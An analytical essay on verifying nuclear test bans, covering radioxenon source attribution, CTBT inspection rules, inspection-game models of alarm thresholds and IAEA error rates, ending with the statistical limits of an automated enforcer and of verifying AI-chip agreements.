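To find out where a sample came from, the IDC uses a computer model called FLEXPART. The model follows large numbers of imaginary particles through recorded winds, either forward from a possible source or backward from a station. For each possible source and release time, it gives a dilution factor M, which is the share of the release that ends up in a cubic metre of air at the station. If a station measures a concentration C, the source must have released

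S = C ÷ M

before correcting for radioactive decay. A small release nearby and a large one far away can produce the same reading, so one sample rarely identifies the source. Dilution affects all forms of xenon equally, which is why analysts can still compare their ratios after the gas has travelled thousands of kilometres.

Samples without xenon also help narrow down the source, because a suspected site becomes less likely if its gas should have passed over a station that found none. *Source localisation and its uncertainty quantification after the third DPRK nuclear test* used 57 samples from four stations, with and without xenon, to locate the source of xenon found in April 2013, about eight weeks after North Korea's test that February. By then, the two shortest-lived forms had decayed away. Liu and colleagues report that the ratio of the remaining two was within the normal range for the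 Japanese station that recorded three of the samples, but the combination of their concentrations stood out.

Analysts could link this gas to a test because North Korea had announced one. If an event is unannounced, gas detected eight weeks later could easily have come from another source. If four stations downwind of a suspicious event each record one abnormal sample a month from civil sources, they will record about eight in two months. Even if the wind model rules out the suspected site for 95% of these, there is a 33% chance that at least one will be consistent with a release from the site. If analysts accept only gas detected in the first week, the chance falls to about 5%.

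That is still 50 times the false-alarm rate assumed for the second check. A matching sample from the first week would have a likelihood ratio of at most about 20, so it would raise the share of true alarms in the running example from 0.26% to about 5%, rather than 70%. Suitable isotope ratios could raise that share further, unless the gas came from an isotope plant.

### Why finding no gas proves little

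Deep burial can keep the gas underground. As early as 1957, the United States fully contained the fission products of the 1.7-kiloton Rainier underground test in Nevada. Gas that escapes may decay on the way, miss every station, or arrive too diluted to measure. Very small tests also produce less xenon, because the amount is proportional to the energy released by fission.

North Korea's nuclear tests show that radioactive gas is unreliable evidence of an explosion. A Swedish instrument similar to those in the monitoring network detected xenon from the first test, in 2006. No one reported any from the second, in 2009, although its seismic signal was stronger.

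Suppose that a well-contained test has a 30% chance of leaving detectable gas, and that gas from other sources is detected 5% of the time. If the probability of a test is 50% beforehand, finding gas raises it to 86%, but finding none lowers it only to 42%. For a negative result to lower it to about 10%, the stations would need a 90% chance of detecting gas from a real test. A government accused of testing therefore cannot clear itself with clean air samples.

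### From a question to an inspection

Once the treaty is in force, a party with a suspicion can question the other state directly, and that state must answer within 48 hours. The party can also go through the Executive Council, which has 51 member states. The council has 24 hours to pass on the question, the suspected state has 48 hours to answer, and the council has another 24 hours to forward the reply. A party that is still dissatisfied can ask for more information and then for a council meeting.

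The treaty encourages states to try consultation first but does not require it. *Article IV*, an American commentary on the treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes consultation as a cheap and relatively non-confrontational way to resolve concerns. An explanation works well as a second check if others can verify it, for example by comparing a mine's blasting records with the time of the event. A bare denial has a likelihood ratio close to one, because guilty and innocent states are about equally likely to issue one.

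A party can request an inspection at any time, based on data from the network, its own satellites and sensors, or both. Some negotiators wanted to exclude national data because a few states have much more of it than others, but the United States insisted on keeping it. The suspected state gets 72 hours to explain itself. The council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour. Abstentions do not count towards the 30, so any 22 members can block an inspection by not voting for it.

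This rule was a compromise. Some states wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, while others wanted the council to approve each one, in some proposals by a two-thirds majority. Requiring thirty votes guards against frivolous requests, but the votes are not independent, because members see much of the same evidence and allies tend to vote together.

Once an inspection is approved, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request and report on their progress within 25 days of the approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate majority vote. An inspection can last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70. FAS's *On-Site Inspections* adds that a team may have up to 40 members, or more during drilling, and that no member may come from the accusing or the accused state.

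The search area may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and measure no more than 50 km across. A circle of that area has a radius of about 18 km, so the seismic location has to be accurate. If the errors in latitude and longitude each have a standard deviation of 10 km, the true location falls inside the circle 80% of the time. At 20 km, this drops to 33%. If the seismic location is poor, inspectors may search the wrong place and find nothing even if there was a test. In the Lop Nur case, a single inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's estimated locations, which are about 59 km apart.

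Xenon-133 also decays quickly. If the IDC published its bulletin within the planned two days, a government requested an inspection immediately and inspectors arrived six days later, only about a third of the gas would be left. If the gas took eight weeks to seep to the surface, less than a thousandth would be left. Inspectors may therefore also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock. Its half-life is 35 days, so about a third would remain after eight weeks. Reactors release some argon-37 too, and *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* argues that scientists need to assess this background before anyone recommends adding argon detectors to the worldwide network.

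The inspected state may protect military secrets unrelated to the inspection, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied. The inspectors only report facts. The council reviews the report, and the conference of all the parties can suspend a state's rights or recommend collective measures against it.

The council must also consider penalties for the accuser if it rejects or ends an inspection because the request was "frivolous or abusive", according to the treaty text from the Centre for International Law. It can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or bar it from the council for a time. An honest request that fails to win 30 votes, or an inspection that finds nothing, does not by itself lead to a penalty. This is sensible because punishing every false alarm would discourage states from checking uncertain cases.

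The treaty's consultation and inspection procedures are not available until it enters into force, as Robert Floyd of the CTBTO pointed out in his second statement on the Lop Nur event. Until then, governments can ask each other questions and arrange voluntary visits, but no government has to answer within 48 hours or admit inspectors. A visit would now be too late to find radioactive xenon from June 2020, because more than 170 half-lives of the longest-lived form had already passed when the United States made its accusation in February 2026.

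### The quota dispute of 1958 to 1963

Inspections were already the main obstacle in the first test-ban negotiations. In July 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met with others in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. The scientists had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996).

Even those data were confusing. The American Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier only up to 400 km away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 km because of a record from Alaska. But the Alaskan record contained many other signals of about the same size that day, and around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves comparable to Rainier's.

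The scientists accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion should push the ground upward first at every distant station, while an earthquake should pull it downward first at some of them. Western delegates did not want to rely on stations run by the suspected state, even if those stations all agreed, because at most stations someone could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

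Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Both sides eventually agreed to recommend a system based on a British proposal for 160 to 170 land-based posts. This system was supposed to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more.

The other 10% would need inspection. Soviet scientists estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' report, which gives this range for earthquakes in "continental areas", so the number in the Soviet Union alone would have been smaller. Inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles (roughly 100 to 200 square kilometres) for each event. If a state carried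 out one secret test a year, only 1% to 5% of the inspections would find it.

The West wanted an inspection for every suspicious event that remained unidentified, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. They then argued over an annual quota. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In November 1961, the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". The West later asked for at least 12 inspections, and TIME reported that the United States was reconsidering its policy because of "more reassuring scientific studies". By February 1963, the United States had lowered its request to seven, while the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

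American officials insisted that the quota had to rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities" and rejected a purely political number, according to an Eisenhower Library document that the human rights group ICAAD has put online. But the two sides also disputed the scientific facts. The Americans estimated 100 events and proposed 20 inspections, which would have covered 20% of them, while the Soviets estimated 20 events and proposed three inspections, which would have covered 15%. Whether or not the negotiators reasoned this way, the two offers were closer as shares of the estimated events than as numbers of inspections.

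As seismology improved, fewer inspections seemed necessary. In March 1963, *Towards a Test Ban*, an article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, argued that better detection had made the American demands appear unwarranted. The talks still ended that year with a treaty that left underground testing legal. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, this made such tests routine.

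More than 1,500 underground nuclear tests took place in the three decades after 1963, and the records showed that seismologists had been too pessimistic about monitoring. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network proposed in 1958. With that network, monitoring would have been about ten times better. But the negotiators could not have known this in 1963, and seismologists learned much of it from explosions that a comprehensive ban would have prevented.

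### Could a few inspections a year deter a tester?

If one of N unidentified events in a year is a test, and inspectors visit k of the events at random, the chance that they visit the test is k ÷ N. The table uses the two 1958 estimates of N, although the true number for the Soviet Union would have been lower. The last two columns show the chance of visiting at least one of six tests.

| Inspections a year | One test among 20 events | One test among 100 events | Six tests among 20 events | Six tests among 100 events |
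|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 3% | 68% | 17% |
| 7 | 35% | 7% | 96% | 36% |
| 20 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 75% |

If one of 100 unidentified events were a nuclear test, inspecting seven at random, the full American quota, would have a 7% chance of catching it. Inspectors would choose more selectively, however. Suppose that a second check removes 90% of the 99 innocent events and keeps a real test 90% of the time. About ten innocent events would remain, and seven inspections would have a 58% chance of reaching the test. The screening raises the chance about eightfold, while going from three inspections to seven only slightly more than doubles it.

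Whether this deters a state from testing depends on what it stands to gain and lose. If inspectors always found the evidence, a 7% chance of a visit would deter a state only if its loss from getting caught were more than 13 times the value of an undetected test. With a 58% chance, the loss would have to be only about three quarters of that value, or about two and a half times the value if inspectors found the evidence only half the time. So a small quota could have deterred a state that needed a series of tests or feared exposure, provided that good seismology narrowed down the candidate events. Under the pessimistic estimates of 1958, it would have been a weak deterrent to a single test.

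A state could also try to use up the quota by setting off large chemical explosions in suspicious places, then test after the inspectors had made their last visit of the year. The other side could counter this by keeping one inspection in reserve, though that would leave fewer for suspicious events earlier in the year. The CTBT has no annual quota, so this tactic would not work against it. But each inspection request needs 30 votes, and repeated false alarms could make those votes harder to win.

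## Choosing a threshold when the other side can react

A government that knows the base rate and can quantify the harm from each kind of error can calculate the best threshold for acting on an alarm. That threshold may change if the other state knows it and considers it when deciding whether to cheat.

### A threshold for a fixed base rate

Let p be the base rate, F the cost of acting against an innocent state, and M the cost of a missed violation, meaning the harm that acting would have prevented. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L brings the odds of a violation to L × p ÷ (1 − p). Acting has the lower expected cost if these odds, multiplied by M, exceed F. The rule is therefore to act if

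L > (F ÷ M) × (1 − p) ÷ p

This is the same as acting when the probability of a violation is higher than F ÷ (F + M).

At the usual base rate of one test in 36,000 events, if needlessly asking the other government for an explanation is a thousandth as bad as missing a test, this mild response requires evidence with a likelihood ratio above 36. An alarm from the invented detector has a ratio of 95, which is enough. If the response is economic sanctions, and imposing them on an innocent state is as bad as missing a test, the required ratio is 36,000, about 380 times what the detector provides. Near a test site where one event in 100 is a test, the required ratios drop to 0.1 for asking and 99 for sanctions. Asking would then make sense even for some events that looked more like earthquakes than explosions, while an alarm from the invented detector would fall just short of justifying sanctions.

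A graph of the detection probability against the false-alarm rate shows every threshold that a detector allows. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls it an identification curve. The curve rises steeply from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the government never accuses anyone, then flattens toward the top right, where the government always makes an accusation. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of evidence that just reaches the threshold, so the cost rule picks the point where the slope equals the right-hand side of the formula. The whole curve is higher for a better detector.

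Suppose a detector gives each event a score. The scores of innocent events follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of tests follow a bell curve of the same width around 3. At the threshold for asking questions, the detector flags 62% of tests and about 127 innocent events a year. At the threshold for sanctions, it flags about one innocent event a century, but only 2% of tests.

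American officials have often rated verification by the detection probability alone, much as both sides did in the Senate in 1999. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that the intelligence community used "high confidence" to mean a detection probability of at least 90%. O'Neill objects that a government could get a perfect score on this measure by declaring a violation every time, however weak the evidence.

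A state that wanted to test would not worry much about a 2% chance of sanctions. If more states tested as a result, the base rate would rise above 1 in 36,000, and a threshold based on the old rate would be wrong.

### A small inspection game

Suppose a state decides each year whether to cheat. It gains 1 unit if it cheats and loses 10 units if it is sanctioned, whether or not it has cheated. The detector now produces one result a year, with a 95% chance of an alarm if the state cheats and 1% if it complies. An enforcer may impose sanctions only after an alarm. For the enforcer, sanctioning an innocent state is twice as bad as missing a violation.

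If the state always complied, every alarm would be false, so the enforcer would ignore them all and the state could cheat safely. If the state always cheated, the enforcer would act on every alarm, and the state would do better to comply. The only equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, is for both sides to be unpredictable.

The state cheats just often enough that the enforcer does equally well by acting on an alarm or ignoring it. By the cost rule, this happens when the odds after an alarm are 2 to 1:

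p ÷ (1 − p) × 95 = 2, so p = 2 ÷ 97 ≈ 2.1%

The enforcer acts on a share r of alarms, just large enough that the state does equally well by cheating or complying:

10 × r × (0.95 − 0.01) = 1, so r ≈ 10.6%

The table shows what happens when one part of the game changes.

| Version of the game | Chance of cheating in a year | Alarms acted on | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.1% | 11% | 67% |
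| False-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 0.2% | 11% | 67% |
| Sanctions cost the state 20 units instead of 10 | 2.1% | 5% | 67% |
| Instead of sanctions, a rebuke that costs the state 2 units and, if wrong, costs the enforcer a fifth of a missed violation | 0.2% | 53% | 17% |
| The same rebuke, but it costs the state only half a unit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth also cuts cheating to about a tenth, so the share of alarms that are true stays at 67%. That share depends only on the enforcer's payoffs. If the rate of cheating were fixed, the same improvement would raise the share to 95%.

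Doubling the sanctions does not reduce cheating, since the enforcer then imposes them only half as often. If harsher sanctions also did more damage when imposed by mistake, the enforcer would be even more reluctant to use them, and cheating would increase. The rebuke works better than sanctions because the enforcer is more willing to use it, but it fails completely once the state loses less from a rebuke than it gains from cheating.

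Few governments act at random, and they don't know each other's costs exactly, so the percentages are only illustrations. But the base rate in this game depends on the detector and on the response to an alarm. Floyd's count of fewer than twelve nuclear tests in three decades may likewise be so low partly because governments expected the network to detect a test.

### When a better detector makes an alarm less convincing

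In the 1980s, Reagan administration officials wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill replied that a better system can produce more ambiguous evidence. A state is less likely to cheat if it knows that monitoring has improved. The monitors know this too, so they have more reason to suspect that an alarm is a mistake.

In his model, an observer decides whether to accuse another state of cheating. The observer gets 1 unit if the state complies and the observer does not accuse it, 0 if the observer accuses it, rightly or wrongly, and −1 if the observer misses a violation. The observer should therefore accuse whenever cheating is more likely than not. The other state loses 1 unit if it cheats and is accused, and gets 0 if it complies. Only that state knows what successful cheating would be worth to it, and the observer considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

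O'Neill solves the game for two detectors. The last row of the table follows from his solution.

| | Original detector | Improved detector |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it has cheated, after no alarm | 50% | 3% |
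| Chance that the observer accuses an innocent state | 22% | 6% |

After an alarm from the improved detector, the observer is as uncertain as it can be, but there is much less cheating and a complying state is much safer. The paper gives the observer's expected benefit as 0.73 with the original detector and 0.89 with the improved one, but these figures are the chances that the observer makes no accusation. The expected benefits calculated from the stated payoffs are 0 and 0.77, so the improved detector is still better, and by a wider margin.

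The extra ambiguity arises in this example because a false accusation harms the observer as much as a justified one helps. The observer is therefore undecided about accusing when the probability of cheating is 50%, where doubt is greatest. If a false accusation did nine times as much harm, the observer would be undecided at 90%, and an alarm from either detector would mean a 90% chance of cheating. The improved detector would then be no more ambiguous than the original, though it would still reduce cheating from 86% to 54%. O'Neill claims only that a better system can be more ambiguous, and his example establishes that.

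His assumption that a false accusation does no harm to an innocent state is harder to accept. If a false accusation hurt a state almost as much as a deserved one, the original detector would deter hardly anyone, because cheating raises the chance of an alarm only from 20% to 30%.

A better detector can lead to more cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the chance of cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3%, while the chance that the observer accuses an innocent state falls from 24% to 10%. The observer uses the improvement mainly to avoid false accusations. The state takes some advantage of this caution, but both sides still prefer the better detector.

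The model also applies to the dispute over a flash that an American satellite recorded near southern Africa in 1979. It looked like a nuclear explosion, but some people argued that the sea there was too rough for a test. A tester might have chosen rough water precisely because nobody would suspect a test there. O'Neill shows that in his model the added difficulty of testing in rough water always makes cheating less likely overall, and that the observer should demand stronger evidence before accusing anyone.

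### Partners who may not need deterring

Every state in that model is tempted to cheat, if only slightly. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, also allows for states whose behavior does not depend on the risk of detection. The monitoring government thinks its treaty partner could be one of three types. A deterrable partner would like to cheat but complies if the risk of detection is high enough. A violator always cheats, and a complier never does. The government chooses a threshold in advance, knowing only how likely each type is.

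The monitoring side can choose the threshold in two ways. The game-theoretic design uses the highest threshold that still deters a deterrable partner, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms. The strictly Bayesian design treats the probability of cheating as fixed and applies the cost rule. It does not set the threshold to deter cheating, so a deterrable partner cheats.

If the partner is certainly not a violator, the comparison between the game-theoretic design and no monitoring at all is simple. Monitoring is better if

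probability that the partner is deterrable > cost of a false challenge × false-alarm rate

where the cost is a fraction of the harm from a missed violation.

Weissenberger works through an example in which a false challenge costs 0.3 and challenging a real violation saves 0.3. The trade-off curve is a quarter circle, so that

(detection probability)² + (1 − false-alarm rate)² = 1

Suppose also that deterrence requires a 60% detection probability. The false-alarm rate is then 20%. Since the partner always complies, only false alarms cause losses, and the government's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The table compares this with the Bayesian design.

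| Chance that the partner is deterrable | Bayesian detection probability | Bayesian false-alarm rate | Bayesian expected loss | Game-theoretic expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 24% | 3% | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The two designs are equally good when the chance is about 6%. Above that, the government does better by accepting false alarms in one year out of five than by letting a deterrable partner cheat. If a more accurate detector could deter cheating at a false-alarm rate of 1%, monitoring would be worthwhile even if the chance were only 0.3%.

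Monitoring is more valuable when there is some chance that the partner is a violator. If the partner certainly cannot be deterred, its behaviour does not depend on the threshold, so the base rate of violations is again fixed.

Weissenberger also considers it natural to err toward a low threshold, particularly when the government is unsure how much its partner wants to cheat. A threshold that is slightly too high fails to deter cheating, so the government's expected benefit drops abruptly, while setting it slightly too low only adds a few false alarms.

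He wrote when American views of the Soviet Union were changing and some experts had begun to argue for less strict verification. His results support their argument if the partner is very probably a complier. But a deterred partner behaves exactly like a complier as long as monitoring continues, so years of compliance are not good evidence that a government can safely stop monitoring.

### Acting on alarms that are all false

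If deterrence works perfectly, nobody cheats and every alarm is false. An enforcer who knows this has no reason to act on an alarm. But if the other state expects the enforcer to ignore alarms, it has no reason to comply.

Weissenberger acknowledges that a government that had secured compliance would be tempted to accept everything its partner did, but he assumes that it keeps to its threshold anyway. O'Neill rejects that assumption. He agrees that a government would benefit from a credible commitment, but thinks that a sensible government would not harm itself by accusing a state it believed innocent unless some mechanism forced it to.

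The small inspection game shows how much this disagreement matters. In the table, the first enforcer decides after each alarm, while the others commit in advance to imposing sanctions after a fixed share of alarms, choosing those alarms at random. The last column counts each false sanction as two missed violations.

| Enforcer's policy | Chance of cheating in a year | Yearly risk of sanctions for an innocent state | Losses per century, in missed violations |
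|---|---|---|---|
| Decides after each alarm | 2.1% | 0.11% | 2.1 |
| Committed to act on 10% of alarms | 100% | 0.10% | 90 |
| Committed to act on 11% | 0% | 0.11% | 0.2 |
| Committed to act on 20% | 0% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| Committed to act on all alarms | 0% | 1% | 2.0 |

Committing to 11% reduces the enforcer's losses to about a tenth with no extra risk to an innocent state. Committing to 10% works very badly, because it falls just short of deterring the state. The 20% policy is a sensible compromise for an enforcer who is unsure what level is needed to deter the state. Acting on every alarm is hardly better than making no commitment, because it causes so many false sanctions.

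The 11% policy would still be hard to defend in public. In a treaty with 180 parties, it would punish an innocent state about once every five years without ever catching a violator. A government that excused an obviously innocent state would weaken the threat against all the others.

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leader" for an inspector who announces a strategy and sticks to it. In a talk on games with a limited number of inspections, von Stengel says that a leader can induce legal behaviour only while some inspections remain. The annual inspection quotas that negotiators discussed between 1958 and 1963 would have had this weakness.

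Something must also make the enforcer keep its commitment. An enforcer that deals with many states over many years may do so to protect its reputation, or the parties could let software impose the penalties. The CTBT has no such mechanism for inspections, because the members of its Executive Council would vote after seeing the evidence. They could always decide that an alarm was probably false, and they would be right if the treaty deterred every state from testing.

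*Inspector Leadership* (2009) notes that both sides want to avoid false alarms. They could agree in advance that an alarm leads first to a check that an innocent state can easily pass. The enforcer would have little reason to skip such a check even if it expected to find nothing, so the threat would remain credible.

### How nuclear inspectors set their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civil plants to weapons. Its inspectors compare a plant's records with what is actually there:

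material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

If the plant handles only separate, countable items, the difference should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. If it processes powders or liquids, some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. The IAEA safeguards glossary gives an expected standard measurement uncertainty of 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% for a separate waste store.

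At a reprocessing plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, the standard deviation of the measurement error would be 10 kg. The agency uses 8 kg as the approximate amount from which a state could make a bomb. If inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate, they raise an alarm when more than about 16 kg seems to be missing, and they have a 20% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. If they accept only a 1% rate, the alarm threshold rises to 23 kg and the chance of detection falls to 6%. At a plant a tenth the size, they would almost certainly detect the same loss at either false-alarm rate. Accounting alone is not enough for large plants, so the agency also uses cameras and seals.

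The 1% and 5% false alarm rates are conventional. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), a book written partly for a German programme that supports the agency, gives them as examples of values used in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger think it would be more natural to calculate the rate that best serves the inspectors' aims, and they present a method for doing so. They admit that nobody has applied it, because it requires knowing what each outcome is worth to both sides.

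When inspectors check only a sample of items, they fix the detection probability instead. According to *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, the aim is to detect the diversion of one "significant quantity", such as 8 kg of plutonium, with a required probability. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, and someone has emptied four. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty container, inspectors must open 44. A thief might instead take half a kilogram from each of 16 containers. The inspectors would then be more likely to open an affected container but would need a more precise measurement to notice the loss.

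A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high if each alarm led to sanctions. With 20 independent material balances, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. But the agency's inspectors first look for an innocent explanation of a discrepancy, and they may conclude that declared material is missing only if they fail to find one. They classify a significant difference in the material balance as a possible "anomaly", which might result from diversion but does not prove it. The cost rule allows a low threshold because following up a false alarm does far less harm than missing enough plutonium for a bomb.

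*Inspector Leadership Games (1992)* points out that if timing does not matter, the overall chances of a false alarm and a missed violation are enough to determine the best test. But timing matters to the agency, which aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger model a plant with a guaranteed check at the end of the year and one earlier inspection at a time the operator cannot predict. In their model, the operator gains more the longer an illegal activity goes undetected.

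Without the earlier inspection, the penalty for cheating would have to exceed the gain from a full year of it. If the earlier inspection makes no errors, a penalty of 37% of that gain is enough. If it misses 10% of violations, the required penalty rises to 41%. A 5% false-alarm rate adds less than one percentage point, assuming that a false alarm causes the operator a loss equal to a fifth of the year's gain. Both errors weaken deterrence, but missed violations matter much more here. These results depend on commitment, because the model assumes that the number of inspections is fixed and that the penalty follows automatically when an inspector detects a violation.

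Arms control treaties rarely have such explicit error rates. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors counted missiles and other treaty items. *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, presents a Bayesian method for quantifying confidence in such counts. The method starts from an assumed level of trust in the treaty partner and adds the uncertainties of each monitoring technology. It simulates plausible inspection data so that analysts can compare monitoring systems and update their confidence as results come in.

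The assumed level of trust serves as a base rate. If analysts use the same level for a weak monitoring system and a strong one, they ignore the strong system's effect on the partner's decision to cheat. In O'Neill's example, keeping the chance of cheating at 53% would have put the probability of a violation after an alarm from the improved detector at 90% instead of the correct 50%.

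## Thresholds for an automated treaty enforcer

An automated enforcer, which would trigger agreed penalties itself, could keep a commitment to act on alarms that a government might prefer to ignore.

### From weighing evidence to imposing penalties

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that sufficiently advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals indefinitely. An institution built on such AI could pursue those goals for millions of years if most of the world's major powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. It could in principle enforce a treaty for that long, but preserving its goals would not help it tell a small explosion from an earthquake. If it made one false accusation a century, it would make 10,000 in a million years.

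Proposals for international agreements on AI itself are more concrete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, all of which would control the chips needed to build the most capable AI systems. Seven would use on-site inspectors, three would put licences in the chips' firmware, and four include kill-switches.

Most work on these agreements is about gathering and assessing evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses matching chips' activity to recorded signatures of approved work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification, some on the chips, some outside them and some reliant on people.

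Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, goes further toward penalties. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every AI training run above a certain size. A joint technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with other evidence. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, from enhanced inspection to suspended access to each other's markets. Daley does not propose that software make these decisions, and he warns that no cryptographic protocol can settle who should judge ambiguous evidence.

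Existing systems do much less than an automated enforcer would. The IDC's software builds events and sets aside those that look natural, but governments make the judgements. The detectors for AI training are research prototypes. An enforcer that detects violations and imposes sanctions without human involvement is an extrapolation from this work, and the thresholds and budgets below are illustrative and don't come from any of these proposals.

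### Three hundred years without a mistake

Suppose the parties to the CTBT let software impose a severe penalty, such as trade sanctions, and accept one false penalty a century. The software classifies 36,000 events a year, or 3.6 million a century, and almost none of them are violations. Its false-alarm rate can therefore be at most 1 in 3.6 million.

To check this, testers would run the enforcer on innocent events and count its mistakes. If the true false-alarm rate is q, the chance of no mistakes in n independent events is about e^(−nq), which falls to 5% when nq is 3. So if the enforcer makes no mistakes in n events, testers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives

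n = 3 × 3.6 million = 10.8 million

innocent events, which the network would take 300 years to record. If the enforcer made one mistake along the way, testers would need about 17 million events, or 474 years of data.

Recording more events a year would not shorten the wait. An enforcer that judged ten times as many events would need a false-alarm rate ten times lower, and demonstrating that rate would take ten times as many error-free events. Showing in this way that a system imposes at most one false penalty a century takes 300 years of error-free operation.

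If an enforcer correctly judged all of the roughly 792,000 events in the IDC's screening record for 2001 to 2024, testers could conclude only that it would impose at most one false penalty about every seven years. Even that is optimistic, because events used to build the enforcer cannot also test it fairly, and aftershocks are not independent of each other. Nobody knows for certain that every event in the archive was innocent, so if the enforcer flagged one, testers would have to decide whether it had made a mistake or found a secret test.

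One shortcut is to assume that the enforcer's scores for innocent events follow a bell curve. A threshold five standard deviations above the average would then give a false-alarm rate of 2.9 in 10 million. But testers would have almost no data that far from the average to check the assumption. Suppose that one innocent event in 10,000 actually comes from a bell curve twice as wide. False penalties would be three times as frequent, about one every 31 years, yet the enforcer would still have a 49% chance of a perfect result when tested on the whole archive.

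Another shortcut is to require two checks. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 1 innocent event in 1,800, or 20 a year, and the second wrongly confirms 1 in 2,000 of those. Testers could measure each rate on ordinary events within a few months, but multiplying the two rates assumes the checks' errors are unrelated. To avoid that assumption, testers would have to try the second check on 6,000 events that the first had wrongly flagged, which would again take 300 years at 20 events a year.

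Testers have even less data on detection. If the enforcer flagged all six tests announced since 2001, testers could be 95% confident only that its detection probability was above 61%. To show with the same confidence that it was at least 95%, they would need 59 tests without a miss. All six tests also happened at one site, apparently without muffling, so they are poor evidence of how well the enforcer would detect a small, muffled test elsewhere. Most records of older explosions are also poor evidence of this.

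### What a better AI could and could not extract

A far better AI would make fewer mistakes of inference, but it could not use information that the sensors never recorded.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated data to test whether readings from a power meter outside a data centre would reveal that the chips were training a large AI model instead of running finished ones for users. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use has a rhythm. In one simulation where the rhythm drifted considerably, a standard test for a fixed rhythm detected 23% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, while a method that followed the drift detected all of them from the same readings.

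For given data and a given false-alarm rate, statistical theory sets a maximum detection probability. The drift-following method was within four percentage points of that maximum at every level of drift, so a better method could have gained little. The meter's sampling rate mattered much more. When the meter took one reading a second instead of 20, the method detected only 33% of runs. At one reading every two seconds, none of the methods did better than chance.

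Seismic monitoring is probably further from its theoretical maximum. Cohen and colleagues' filters used only simple summaries of each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude, and an AI that read the full waveforms from every station might do much better. But the best filter still let through 28% of false events, even though its designers had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Detecting nuclear tests is a different task, but an enforcer that imposed severe penalties would need an error rate about a million times lower. It would also have only six recent examples to learn from.

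No algorithm can recover a signal that no station recorded. Access to Chinese seismic records would probably help more than better software in assessing the 2020 event near Lop Nur.

Severe penalties would require a much better detector. When limited to one false penalty a century, the bell-curve detector catches only 2% of tests, with the average scores of tests and innocent events three standard deviations apart. To catch 90% under the same limit, it would need a gap of 6.3 standard deviations. Better inference could widen the gap for signals that the software now uses poorly, but for a small, muffled explosion far from any station, only more sensors are likely to help.

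An advanced AI might also search satellite images, purchase records and intercepted messages for supporting evidence. More data brings more chances for coincidence. In a screening example by Pollanen, a system that flagged anyone with at least 15 matches among 1,000 indicators would flag about 226 innocent people in a million. If it checked 2,000 indicators with the same threshold, it would flag about 83,000.

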